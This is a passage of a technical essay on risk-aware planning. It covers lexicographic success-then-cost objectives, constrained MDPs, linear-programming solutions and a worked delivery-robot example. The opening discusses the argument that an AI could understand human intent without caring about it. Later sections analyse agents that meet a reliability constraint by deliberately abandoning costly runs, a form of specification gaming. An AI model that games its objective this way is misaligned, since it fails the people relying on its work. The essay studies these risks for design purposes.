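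Matthew Barnett took this position in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), citing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said, and it could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked. He therefore did not expect AIs of the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. He thought that people at MIRI had expected specifying human values to be hard, and that language models had turned out to be good at it.

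Barnett also reports the usual answer from MIRI's side, that an AI can know what people want without caring about it. He accepts the distinction and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. His evidence shows that a trained model can interpret an instruction sensibly, and ordinary use of language models supports this. It is weaker evidence about a system under strong pressure to succeed, which might understand that nobody wants a flood and still cause one.

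The broomstick example was also partly a theoretical puzzle. Soares said in his talk that even with an arbitrarily large computer he could not build a smarter-than-human system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. Barnett's answer relies on a model that has learnt from human writing roughly how much water is enough, but it does not supply the missing formula. Whether the model acts on this depends on its training, and a reward of 1 for every answer that passes an automatic check does not penalise effort.

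## Success first, cost second: ranking the objectives

Freire and Delgado regard the long walk to the bridge as a mistake, because few people would go that far to avoid such a small risk. But some failures are so bad that people want to avoid them whatever it takes. A planner for such cases can rank its objectives, maximising the probability of success first and using cost only to choose between policies that are equally likely to succeed. Planning researchers call this ordering lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

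### When no saving makes up for failure

Kolobov and colleagues motivate the ranking with a group of climbers planning an ascent of Mount Everest. Every ascent carries some risk of death, and the example assigns a climber's death an infinite cost. Ordinary planning, which minimises expected cost, then cannot distinguish between routes. A route with a 1% chance of death has an expected cost of 0.99 times its normal cost plus 0.01 times infinity, which is infinite. A route with a 50% chance of death also has an infinite expected cost, so the planner would rate the two as equally good.

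Minimising expected cost fails only when every policy risks a dead end. If some policy is certain to reach the goal at a finite cost, it beats every policy that might hit a dead end, because those have infinite expected cost. No policy for climbing Everest is certain to succeed, so Kolobov and his co-authors first maximise the probability of reaching the summit, then choose the lowest-cost policy among those that achieve the maximum. They call this model iSSPUDE, for a stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty.

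A ranking also helps when people can't agree on how much of one objective to give up for another. *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot in a burning building whose first priority is to save as many lives as possible and whose second is to use as little energy as possible, so nobody has to decide how much energy a life is worth.

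Ranking success above cost also means that designers don't have to know in advance how safe the system can be. A rule such as "succeed with probability at least 0.95" can't be met if the best policy achieves 0.9, and is needlessly lax if the best policy achieves 0.999 at little extra cost. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) stress this advantage for agents that learn by trial and error, because their designers may not know what level of safety the environment allows.

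### Finding the cheapest of the best policies

A planner can solve the ranked problem as two ordinary problems, one after the other. Kolobov and colleagues published the method in 2012, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues later proved a version that counts steps instead of general costs. It works as follows:

1. Compute V(s), the highest possible probability of success, for every state.
2. Remove the dead ends. In every other state, remove each action that lowers V.
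3. Replace each remaining transition probability with P′(s, a, s′) = P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) / V(s).
4. In this new model, find the policy with the lowest expected cost.

The new probability P′(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a led from s to s′, given that the run went on to reach the goal. Moves to promising states become more likely, and moves into dead ends get probability 0 because V is 0 there. The new probabilities still add up to 1, since the average of V(s′) after a value-preserving action equals V(s).

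In the four-state example, V is 0.75 at both "start" and "ready", and step 2 removes the risky procedure because it lowers V. Step 3 changes the probabilities of the safe procedure to

- 0.3 × 1/0.75 = 0.4 for finishing,
- 0.6 × 0.75/0.75 = 0.6 for returning to "start", and
- 0.1 × 0/0.75 = 0 for failing.

In the new model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 and no failure is permanent, so the system needs 2.5 attempts on average. Each attempt takes two steps, one to reach "ready" and one to run the procedure, so the successful runs of the original system take five steps on average.

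The method gives the right probabilities for whole runs because the factors V(s′)/V(s) cancel. For a run that goes from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to the goal, they multiply to

V(s₁)/V(s₀) · V(s₂)/V(s₁) · 1/V(s₂) = 1/V(s₀).

The probability of every successful run therefore grows by the same factor, 1/V(s₀). Since V(s₀) is the overall probability of success, the new probabilities are the original ones conditioned on success.

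Step 4 also rules out the "wait" action, which step 2 keeps because it preserves V. The lowest-cost policy never waits, since each wait adds to the cost and gains nothing. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used this method to find a policy that crosses their frozen lake in about 34 steps instead of 345. Step 4 works only if waiting has a positive cost, and Kolobov and colleagues assume there are no zero-cost loops.

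The procedure takes polynomial time when the second objective is the number of steps, and existing model checkers can carry out both halves. The new model has no dead ends, so step 4 is a kind of problem they could already solve.

### Why failed runs do not count towards the cost

A robot that has fallen into a hole never reaches its goal. If the planner counts the steps to the goal, that run has an infinite count, which makes the average over all runs infinite too.

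Stopping the clock when the robot reaches a dead end makes the average time finite, but it rewards failing quickly. Suppose two policies both succeed with probability 0.9. The first takes 30 minutes when it succeeds and 1 minute when it fails. The second takes 25 minutes to succeed and 60 to fail. Over all runs, the first averages 27.1 minutes and the second 28.5, so the first looks better, but only because it fails sooner. If the length of a failed run doesn't matter, as when failure means that the climbers die, the second policy is better.

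Conditioning on success is safe only because the probability of success comes first. On its own, it would favour reckless policies. A route along the edge of a hole that succeeds one time in ten, and takes 10 steps when it does, would beat a detour that always succeeds in 12, because the average would leave out the failures. With the probability of success ranked first, the agent prefers the detour, since steps are compared only between policies that are equally likely to succeed.

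By the same reasoning, the conditional cost is a poor criterion when failure means only a lost parcel, because it excludes the hour the robot spent failing, which is a real loss to its owner.

### Service robots that do as much as they can

*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) applies a ranking of objectives to office robots. The robots plan on a map that gives the chance of getting from one place to another, and the time it takes, for each time of day. In one example, a robot trying to pass a staff kitchen gets stuck with probability 0.1 in the morning and 0.4 at lunchtime, when the area is crowded.

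A task might be to check several rooms, some of which could be behind closed doors. If one door is closed, the full task is impossible, but the owner would still like the robot to check the others. Lacerda and colleagues therefore rank three objectives:

1. maximise the probability of completing the task;
2. make as much progress on it as possible;
3. minimise the expected time.

They measure progress on the automaton that tracks the task, as the reduction in distance between its current state and "success". They deliberately leave the building out of this distance because, in the combined model, a closed door makes every later state a dead end, and the distance would be the same for all dead ends.

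Their algorithm updates the three values together and uses a lower objective only when actions tie on all the higher ones. Once a closed door makes the full task impossible, every action has a success probability of 0, so the algorithm chooses between actions by progress and time. A planner that only maximises the probability of success has no basis for choosing in these states, and in the simulations the robot using one stopped at the first closed door.

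The order matters. If time came first, the quickest way to finish might be to make the task impossible straight away. If progress came first, the robot might choose a plan that always gets close to completing the task but can never complete it.

In one simulation the robot had to visit three rooms without entering a spot where it might block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. The robot took a detour to avoid a direct route that carried a 0.2 chance of ending up on the forbidden spot. It completed the task with probability 0.729, which is 0.9³, so it failed only when it found a door closed. Using the direct route once before the task was complete would have cut this to about 0.58. The expected time was 17.27 seconds, averaged over successful runs (18.27 seconds) and failed runs (14.58 seconds). Failed runs were shorter because a closed door left the robot with fewer rooms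 to visit. Lacerda and colleagues include failed runs in the time they minimise, which makes sense for a robot whose failed runs still do useful work.

The detour in this simulation is easy to justify, but the ranking would have required it even if the direct route had carried a one-in-a-million risk.

The method is also fast enough for real buildings. The team used it on a robot at sites including an elder-care home in Vienna and offices in England, for up to four months at a time. For a delivery task on a site of more than 2,000 square metres, with four doors that somebody had to hold open, the robot's computer built and solved the model to get a usable policy in under seven seconds.

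### Several goals and an opponent

The ranking extends to longer lists of objectives and harder settings. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use the same two stages to maximise first the probability of staying safe, then the average reward per step over the safe runs.

Chatterjee and colleagues add an opponent, who chooses the actions in some states and tries to make the goals fail. The goals are to reach certain states or avoid others, and they have a fixed order of priority. The algorithm works through them in that order, each time removing the actions that are not optimal for that goal. Choosing only from the remaining actions does not guarantee that the agent reaches a target state, so the algorithm must also require this explicitly.

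They prove that the agent always has an optimal strategy that uses no randomisation and requires it to remember only which goals it has already met or missed. Without a ranking, several reachability goals against an opponent are much harder to handle, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide which combinations of success probabilities the agent can guarantee. A ranking avoids this question because the agent never has to weigh one goal against another.

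In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues allow any number of ranked costs for an agent that must satisfy a temporal-logic formula with certainty. Some of these costs count only the worst single step, such as the tightest gap a robot must pass through. In their grid, two gateways connect the left side to the right, one with a cost of 90 and the other with a cost of 30. The agent uses the gateway with the lower cost, even when that makes the path longer.

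If only the worst step counts, the agent can again loop forever without making its score worse, because after a step with a cost of 30, further steps with costs of 30 or less add nothing. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps and setting a large penalty for missing the limit.

### A utility with two parts

Economists and philosophers often hold that a rational agent maximises the expected value of a single number, its utility. A ranking of objectives cannot generally be written as one number, so it may look irrational. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) responds by examining which assumption a ranking breaks.

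The standard argument for a single number comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived it from four axioms about preferences between gambles. The first two are that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences contain no cycles. Under the third, independence, mixing the same third gamble into both options does not change which one the agent prefers. Under the fourth, continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

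Let A be success at low cost, B success at high cost and C death. Continuity implies that, at some probability of death, the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. The Everest climbers described by Kolobov and colleagues would reject the gamble at any probability of death above 0.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms, but need not satisfy continuity, still maximises an expected utility. The utility is then a list of numbers, which the agent compares in dictionary order. Hausner's theorem does not specify the list's length. Shakerinava and colleagues get a list of two by adding an axiom they call "Safety First", which says that some outcome is so bad that any gamble with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. The first number then represents the probability of avoiding that outcome,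 and the second represents the expected utility when the agent avoids it.

"Safety First" only ranks gambles with no risk of disaster above gambles with some risk, but together with independence it also ranks a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose gamble p has a 10% chance of disaster and gamble q has a 20% chance. Independence lets us remove the 10% chance of disaster that they share. The rest of p is safe, while the rest of q still has a one in nine chance of disaster. "Safety First" ranks the rest of p higher, so p is better than q, whatever else the two gambles offer.

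Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to decisions over time, assuming that past events do not change the agent's preferences about the future. If future rewards are also discounted, there is always a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as with an ordinary reward. They point out that hard constraints do not guarantee this.

The theorems show that an agent with a ranking can be consistent, but not that many people have such preferences. Continuity requires only that the climber accept some chance of death, perhaps one in a trillion, in return for something better. Anyone who crosses a road to buy a newspaper accepts a greater risk than that. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice.

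"Safety First" also supports a slightly different ranking from putting success first. A climber who stays at base camp has no chance of reaching the summit and almost no chance of dying on the way up. The axiom therefore ranks staying at base camp above a dangerous ascent, whereas iSSPUDE ranks it below every ascent that might succeed. The two agree only if every run that misses the goal counts as the catastrophe, which is plausible for a rescue but not for a parcel delivery.

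Kolobov and colleagues prove that, for any one finite model, a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the best policies exactly those that the ranking selects. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was sufficient, and solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster than solving the ranked one. The delivery robot would need a penalty of about 109,000 to prefer route 1 to route 3. No single penalty works for all models, because a smaller difference in the probability of success needs a larger penalty to outweigh the same cost.

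### What the delivery robot gains from a ranking

When all its routes are open, the delivery robot gains nothing from ranking the objectives. Route 1 has the highest probability of success, so the robot still takes it regardless of cost.

If route 1 is closed, cost decides between routes 2 and 3. Route 3 has the lower cost, so the robot takes it and breaks something. A pure maximiser choosing between the two at random would do so only half the time. Adding cost as a second objective makes the damage certain here because the lower-cost route is also the harmful one. Ranking damage above cost would send the robot along route 2, but only if somebody had thought of the damage and could measure it. Even then, if route 1 were open, the robot would take it and cause the damage.

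### When values come from data

Objectives below the top of the ranking matter only when options tie on the higher ones, so a ranking is more useful when ties are common. The structure of some tasks creates many ties, which lower objectives can then break. If three doors must all be open, the robot has the same chance of success whatever order it visits the rooms in, even if the estimate for each door is slightly wrong. Wandering in a part of the frozen lake without holes also leaves V exactly the same.

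Other ties are coincidences, and these usually disappear when the probabilities are estimated from experience. Suppose that routes 2 and 3 both have a true success probability of 0.99, and that the robot tries each of them 1,000 times. The two routes will have the same number of successes only about 9% of the time. Otherwise the ranking selects whichever route happened to do better in the trials, whatever it costs. More data does not help, because with a million trials of each route the counts match only about 0.3% of the time.

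Reinforcement learning has this problem even with structural ties, because the agent estimates each action's value separately and from noisy experience. Skalse and colleagues deal with it by adding a tolerance, τ. Their agent learns a separate set of action values for each objective. In each state, it keeps every action whose first value is within τ of the best, then applies the same test to the remaining actions using the second value, and repeats this for each later objective. They also give a version that adjusts a policy directly, improving the second objective while keeping the first close to the level already reached. The permitted gap shrinks during learning.

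Skalse and colleagues prove that the first version converges to the correctly ranked policy if τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Read literally, this condition excludes exact ties, which are the only cases in which a lower objective should count, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference. They call the condition quite strong because, in general, nobody can know that difference before learning the values.

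For a tolerance τ of any size, they prove a weaker guarantee that the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the first objective in the long run, where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.1. If the first objective is a reward of 1 for success, the agent could lose up to 0.1 of that reward over a whole run by giving up a seemingly negligible amount at every step.

They tested their methods in three simulated environments, with safety ranked above performance:

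- **Balancing a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe zone.** All the ranked methods learned fairly safe behaviour. The two that adjust the policy directly avoided the unsafe area most aggressively and earned less reward for it.
- **Crossing a large grid with unsafe squares.** One ranked method was the safest of all those tested and earned no reward whatsoever. Two others earned the most reward, and were about as safe as most of the rival methods.
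- **Driving through a busy junction.** Every method, ranked or not, had about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, but the cars still learned to reach their destination more often.

The agent that earned nothing on the grid resembles the climber at base camp. If crossing adds any risk, the ranking requires the agent to stay away from the goal, though it may simply have failed to learn. Skalse and colleagues describe the result at the junction as graceful failure, because the agent improves on its second objective when the first is too difficult. But an operator who had good reason to put safety first might prefer that a car stay parked if it could not learn to avoid collisions.

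*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a similar tolerance and gives a typical reason for it. Two actions may have learned values of 0.999 and 0.998 only because learning has not finished, but a strict ranking would still discard the second. The tolerance applies to every objective except the last, where the agent takes the best remaining action.

But 0.999 and 0.998 may also be accurate. If they are probabilities of success, the second action fails twice as often as the first, and by the Everest argument no saving can justify that kind of difference. A tolerance treats noise and a real difference of the same size alike, so an agent that uses one will sometimes accept a higher risk of failure to save money. With a tolerance of 0.01, the delivery robot would keep routes 1, 2 and 3 and take route 3, the cheapest.

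## Enough success, then least cost: constraining the probability

A tolerance lets an agent give up a little reliability at every step, so the designer may not know how much it will lose over a whole run. A constraint fixes the total instead. The designer states a required probability of success, λ, and the agent solves this problem:

minimise E[cost] subject to Pr(success) ≥ λ.

Setting a required probability of success and then minimising cost suits many engineering problems, because the people who order a system often know how reliable it has to be. A courier company might promise that 95% of parcels will arrive and build the refunds for the rest into its prices. If its robots deliver 99.9%, the company has paid for more reliability than it promised.

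A constraint also prevents the unlimited sacrifices in Freire and Delgado's theorem. In the billion-unit example, an agent with λ = 0.999 takes the action that costs 1. In the river example, if the chance of a push is 0.4, an agent with λ = 0.99 can swim across from row 10, so it need not walk to the bridge.

Researchers call this model a constrained MDP. Csaba Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), describes it as an MDP with several reward functions, one to optimise and the others to restrict what policies can do. He thinks the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives.

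### Solving the problem by counting visits

A computer can solve the problem by linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. The probabilities in a policy are unsuitable unknowns, because the chance of a run multiplies them together. The usual choice is x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Everything else is then a weighted sum:

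- **Flow.** The agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, counting the start of the run as one entry. For every state s that does not end the run, Σ x(s, a) over all actions a equals Σ P(s′, a′, s) · x(s′, a′) over all s′ and a′, plus 1 if s is the starting state.
- **Success.** Pr(success) = Σ x(s, a) · P(s, a, goal), because a run enters the goal at most once.
- **Cost.** E[cost] = Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a), where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s.

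The program finds the non-negative values of x with the lowest cost that satisfy the flow equations and give a success probability of at least λ. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

In the four-state example, a safe attempt costs 5 and a risky one costs 8, including the step from "start" to "ready". Let x and y be the expected numbers of safe and risky attempts. The system arrives at "ready" once at the beginning and again after six in ten safe attempts, so x + y = 1 + 0.6x. It succeeds with probability 0.3x + 0.5y, at a cost of 5x + 8y. For λ = 0.6, the lowest-cost solution is x = 1 and y = 0.6. The system should therefore choose the safe procedure with probability 1/1.6 = 0.625 each time it reaches "ready", and the risky one otherwise. It then succeeds with probability 0.6 at a cost of 9.8, while the policy that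 maximises success achieves 0.75 at a cost of 12.5.

The method takes polynomial time in the size of the model. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is exact for several reachability goals at once, provided a run ends when it reaches any of them. Every solution of their linear program gives a policy without memory, and policies with memory can't do better. They first prepare the model, because a policy that loops forever can make the expected number of visits to a state infinite.

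### The frontier between success and cost

Etessami and co-authors also study the full range of trade-offs. In their example, an agent chooses between three actions. Action A reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. Action B reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. Action C reaches each target with probability 0.5. The agent can also choose at random. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C, it reaches target 1 with probability 0.55 and target 2 with probability 0.25. A pair of probabilities is achievable if some policy does at least that well on both targets. The Pareto frontier consists of the achievable pairs where improving one probability means lowering the other.

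Success and cost have a frontier of the same kind. For the delivery robot, it has corners at staying put, route 4, route 3 and route 1, and the robot reaches the points in between by randomising:

| Required success λ | Cheapest policy | Expected cost | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | route 4 with probability 5/9, otherwise stay put | 2.78 | 0 |
| 0.9 | route 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | route 3 with probability 5/9, otherwise route 4 | 13.33 | 5/9 |
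| 0.99 | route 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.995 | route 1 with probability 5/9, otherwise route 3 | 564.44 | 1 |
| 0.999 | route 1 | 1000 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, route 4 alone is too unreliable and route 3 alone is more reliable than necessary. If the robot takes route 3 with probability p, its probability of success is 0.99p + 0.90(1 − p), which equals 0.95 when p = 5/9. Its expected cost is then 20 · 5/9 + 5 · 4/9 = 13.33, a third less than always taking route 3. A company could get the same averages without randomising by sending five of every nine parcels along route 3 and four along route 4.

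Route 2 never appears in the table because it costs three times as much as route 3 and is no more reliable. If somebody listed the damage as something to avoid, one more inequality would rule out that damage. The robot would then mix routes 2 and 4 at λ = 0.95, at a cost of 35.56 per parcel.

In larger models, the frontier can have too many corners to list. Etessami and colleagues construct models in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. They also show that a program can approximate the frontier to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time, so a designer can still see roughly what each level of reliability costs.

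### What a small concession can save

The delivery figures are invented, but *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off in three simulated control problems. The method divides the possible positions and speeds into cells and computes a set of allowed control inputs for each cell. The success probability is at least λ whichever of these inputs the controller uses. While the system runs, a second program picks the allowed input with the lowest predicted cost over the next few steps. The sets of allowed inputs resemble Dräger and colleagues' multi-strategies, which also leave several actions open.

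The baseline allows only one input per cell, chosen to maximise the guaranteed probability of success regardless of cost. The researchers ran each controller 100 times on three problems: a "mountain car" with limited power, a simple moving object called a double integrator, and a Dubins car, which has to steer around obstacles.

| Problem | Baseline: guaranteed success | Baseline: average cost | With sets: guaranteed success | With sets: average cost |
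|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.991 | 192.80 | 0.987 | 90.96 |
| Double integrator | 0.999 | 141.21 | 0.898 | 124.79 |
| Dubins car | 0.997 | 1770.68 | 0.992 | 1729.71 |

The mountain car's cost fell by 52.8%, while its guaranteed probability of success fell by 0.4 percentage points. That trade is worthwhile for most purposes, although the highest failure rate the guarantee allows rose from 0.9% to 1.3%. The double integrator's cost fell by 11.6%, while its guaranteed probability of success fell by ten percentage points.

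Larger sets did not always reduce cost further. The largest ones lowered the mountain car's guarantee to 0.744 and raised its cost slightly, to 92.38. They also lowered the Dubins car's guarantee to 0.121 and raised its cost to 1909.15. Riccardi and colleagues recommend stopping just before the guarantee starts to fall sharply.

The figures only approximate the best achievable trade-off between cost and probability, because the guaranteed probability is a lower bound on the real one and the controller finds a low cost but not necessarily the lowest. Some of the mountain car's saving may have been possible without any loss of reliability, since the baseline was not optimised for cost.

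### Several requirements at once

A task can have several requirements, each with its own probability. Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2018), in *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints*, look for the cheapest policy that is certain to reach a goal and satisfies each of several temporal-logic formulas with a required probability. One of their test problems uses the film robots Wall-E and Eve, who move between rooms along a corridor. Wall-E must end up at the far end, and the other requirements are:

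- Wall-E and Eve meet at some point, with probability at least 0.5;
- once together they stay together, with probability 1;
- until they meet, Eve is never more than three steps from a room, with probability at least 0.8;
- Eve visits the first three rooms, with probability 1;
- Wall-E visits no room twice, except possibly the last, with probability at least 0.8.

The linear program needs only one extra constraint for each formula, but the model grows quickly because each formula also needs an automaton to track it. With five rooms, the standard method used an automaton with 2,857 states for the rule against visiting a room twice. Baumgartner and colleagues replaced it with a more compact kind that has 48 states. They also built only the parts of the model that looked useful, solving a series of growing linear programs. Their best version was faster than PRISM, a widely used model checker,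 on the larger problems.

The best policy may need memory as well as randomness. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, give an example that amounts to reaching a goal as often as possible while visiting a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. Each run begins in one of two places, with probability 0.5 each:

1. From start 1, the agent can try for the checkpoint, which works one time in ten and always brings it back to start 1. It can also go to the goal, where it must then stay.
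2. From start 2, it can go to the goal or to a checkpoint, and it can never leave either.

At start 1, the agent should keep trying until it has visited the checkpoint and then go to the goal, which achieves both aims with certainty. It needs memory to do this, because its position is the same before and after the visit. At start 2, it should choose the goal with probability 0.2 and the checkpoint with probability 0.8. Overall, it visits the checkpoint with probability 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6. Without randomising, it would have to choose the checkpoint every time at start 2 and would reach the goal with probability only 0.5.

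Xuan and Wang supply the memory by adding an automaton for each requirement. They prove that the agent has to balance the two requirements only until it has met one. From then on, it can follow the best policy for the other.

### Failing on purpose to save money

At λ = 0.5, the delivery robot needs to deliver only 50% of its parcels. Route 4 would deliver 90% of them at a cost of 5 units each, while leaving a parcel at the depot costs nothing. The robot therefore takes route 4 with probability 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and otherwise stays put. This lowers its expected cost to 2.78 units per parcel, but it means the robot deliberately leaves four parcels in nine at the depot.

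Once the requirement is met, the constrained agent will give up any amount of further success for a slightly lower cost, whereas the probability maximiser accepts too high a cost for more success. Suppose the required success probability λ is 0.9 and a new route always succeeds and costs 5.01. The constrained robot uses it for 90% of the parcels and leaves the other 10% behind, at an average cost of 4.51.

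Whether this is a fault depends on the owner. If parcels beyond the required number really are worthless, leaving them at the depot is correct. Usually they are worth something, and λ was meant as a minimum. There are several ways to stop the robot from treating it as a target:

- **Set λ to the highest achievable probability.** The agent then has no spare success to give up. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a criterion called MCMP (minimum cost given maximum probability), which counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. But this is a ranking again, and it sends the delivery robot back to route 1.
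- **Require certainty where it is possible.** Baumgartner and colleagues' robots cannot save money by never arriving, because every policy must reach the goal with probability 1. They can still save money by breaking the rules that have to hold only 80% of the time. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, require the whole formula to hold with probability 1 and minimise the average cost between visits to a chosen place, such as a data upload point. Their method does not apply if every policy has some chance of failure.
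- **Average the cost over successful runs only.** Roche and colleagues minimise this conditional cost. Leaving parcels at the depot then saves nothing, because a successful delivery by route 4 still costs 5.
- **Forbid randomising.** At λ = 0.5, the robot would have to take route 4 every time.
- **Fix the budget and maximise success.** With an average of 5 units per parcel to spend, the robot always takes route 4. It leaves parcels behind only if the budget is smaller than that, but with a budget of 1000 it would take route 1.

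An agent can lower its conditional cost by abandoning high-cost runs that it could have completed. Suppose a delivery costs 5 when the road is clear and 100 when it is blocked, and each happens half the time. If the robot always delivers, its successful runs cost 52.5 on average. If λ is 0.5, it can lower this average to 5 by giving up whenever the road is blocked, because abandoned runs are excluded from it.

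Forbidding randomisation has the same weakness, since the robot can follow a fixed rule of giving up when the road is blocked. It also makes the calculation harder. If the robot may face many situations, and in each can either succeed at some cost or fail at no cost, choosing where to succeed is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With randomisation, the robot can start with the lowest-cost situations and randomise in the last one it needs to reach the required probability.

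Penalising failure addresses the cause more directly. A penalty of 6 for each undelivered parcel is enough to make route 4 better than staying put. But the designer then has to put a value on each delivery, which the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Where the number comes from

λ can look arbitrary. A requirement of 0.95 accepts a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9501 and rejects one at 0.9499, although hardly anybody would notice the difference. The choice can also be expensive. A designer who writes 0.999 instead of 0.99 out of habit raises the delivery robot's expected cost from 20 to 1000.

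The frontier makes this less of a problem, because it lets the designer see the trade-off between success and cost before choosing. Between 0.90 and 0.99, each extra percentage point of success raises the delivery robot's expected cost by 1.67 units. Above 0.99, the increase is about 1,089 units per point. Most people who saw those figures would stop at 0.99 or earlier unless failure were a disaster. The sharp cut-off also matters less than it seems to, because randomising makes the expected cost change gradually. Moving λ from 0.9499 to 0.9501 raises it by about 0.03 units.

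With a ranking, the designer doesn't have to choose a number, but only because the ranking requires the highest possible probability, whatever else must be sacrificed. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a path to a target beside an unsafe region. Allowing some risk can give a shorter path through the region, while allowing none gives the same path as the ranking. Either way, the designer is deciding how much risk to accept, and a constraint makes that decision explicit.

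### When no policy meets the requirement

If λ is higher than the best achievable probability, the linear program has no solution. The four-state system can't succeed with probability above 0.75, so at λ = 0.8 the method produces no policy. For a robot already at work, having no policy may be worse than having one that succeeds 75% of the time.

Before deployment, however, the failure is useful because it shows the owner that the system as built can't meet the requirement, so somebody has to improve the equipment or lower the standard. A maximiser would return its best policy anyway, and an owner who didn't check the probability of success might never find out that it was too low. Designers can also compute the highest achievable probability first and, if it is below λ, use the policy that achieves it.

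Another response is to relax the task. *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, by Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, describes a home robot that has to carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or passing through the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, so the robot succeeds with a probability of only 0.6. The user assigns a cost of 1 to passing through the bedroom, 10 to stopping somewhere other than the kitchen, and very large costs to all other violations. The robot can go through the bedroom and deliver the dishes with certainty, at a violation cost of 1. The method computes the whole frontier between the probability of success and the expected violation cost, and the user chooses a point on it.

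Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints*, consider tasks that may be impossible. In their example, a robot must keep visiting two bases while avoiding obstacles, but obstacles surround one of the bases. In order of priority, the robot should complete the task with the desired probability, violate it as little as possible if it is infeasible, and minimise the cost. Lacerda and colleagues' service robots similarly make as much progress as they can when a door is closed, but this robot may also break rules. How safe this is depends on whether somebody has given each violation a sensible cost.

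### A guarantee on average and the run at hand

A requirement of 0.95 constrains the average over all runs, so a particular run can have a lower chance of success. Once the delivery robot has tossed its coin, the parcel in its tray has either a 0.99 or a 0.90 chance of arriving. At λ = 0.5, four customers in nine have no chance of receiving their parcel. In Xuan and Wang's example, the agent visits the checkpoint with probability 0.9 overall, but with probability only 0.8 in runs from start 2. Letting reliable runs make up for unreliable ones is fine for a company that cares about the total number of parcels delivered, but much less so for a hospital whose patients each want a good chance.

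Any individual run can fail when the probability of success is below 1, even at the maximiser's 0.999. The designer can impose a separate requirement for each starting state or each customer. In Xuan and Wang's example, requiring 0.9 from each start would prevent success from start 1 from making up for failure from start 2, and the agent would reach the goal with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6.

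For some requirements, even a probability of 1 is not strict enough. A system that keeps waiting with probability 0.99 at each step will eventually proceed with probability 1, but a run in which it waits forever is still possible. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (2026) studies constraints that must hold on every possible run, including the one at hand. An agent can guarantee this only when it can enforce the requirement whatever happens, so such a constraint suits a rule like "never enter the bedroom" better than a promise to cross slippery ice.

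### What constrained policies lose

Under a constraint, unlike a ranking, there may be no deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues, citing *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, attribute this difference to the fact that a ranking violates only the continuity axiom, while a constraint also violates independence.

The delivery robot shows how mixing the same third gamble into two options can reverse a preference. With λ = 0.95, it prefers route 3 to route 4, because route 4 does not meet the requirement. Now suppose a colleague delivers half of the parcels at no cost and never fails. If the robot takes route 4 for the other half, the overall probability of success is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.90 = 0.95, which meets the requirement. The robot now prefers route 4 because it has a lower cost, even though nothing has changed about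 the parcels it carries or the routes available to it.

This is sensible for a company that has promised 95% overall, because the colleague's perfect record leaves room for more failures elsewhere. It is awkward for the agent, which can't work out what to do from its current state alone and has to know how likely the other situations were. If it solves the problem again halfway through without taking these into account, it may abandon its plan. Suppose the robot is working alone again and recalculates after tossing the coin. If the toss selected route 4, the robot will find that 0.90 is too low. If it selected route 3, the robot will find that a mixture would have a lower cost. In both cases the robot would want to toss the coin again, so it has to commit to the first result.

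## Stopping at good enough: thresholds, slack and aspirations

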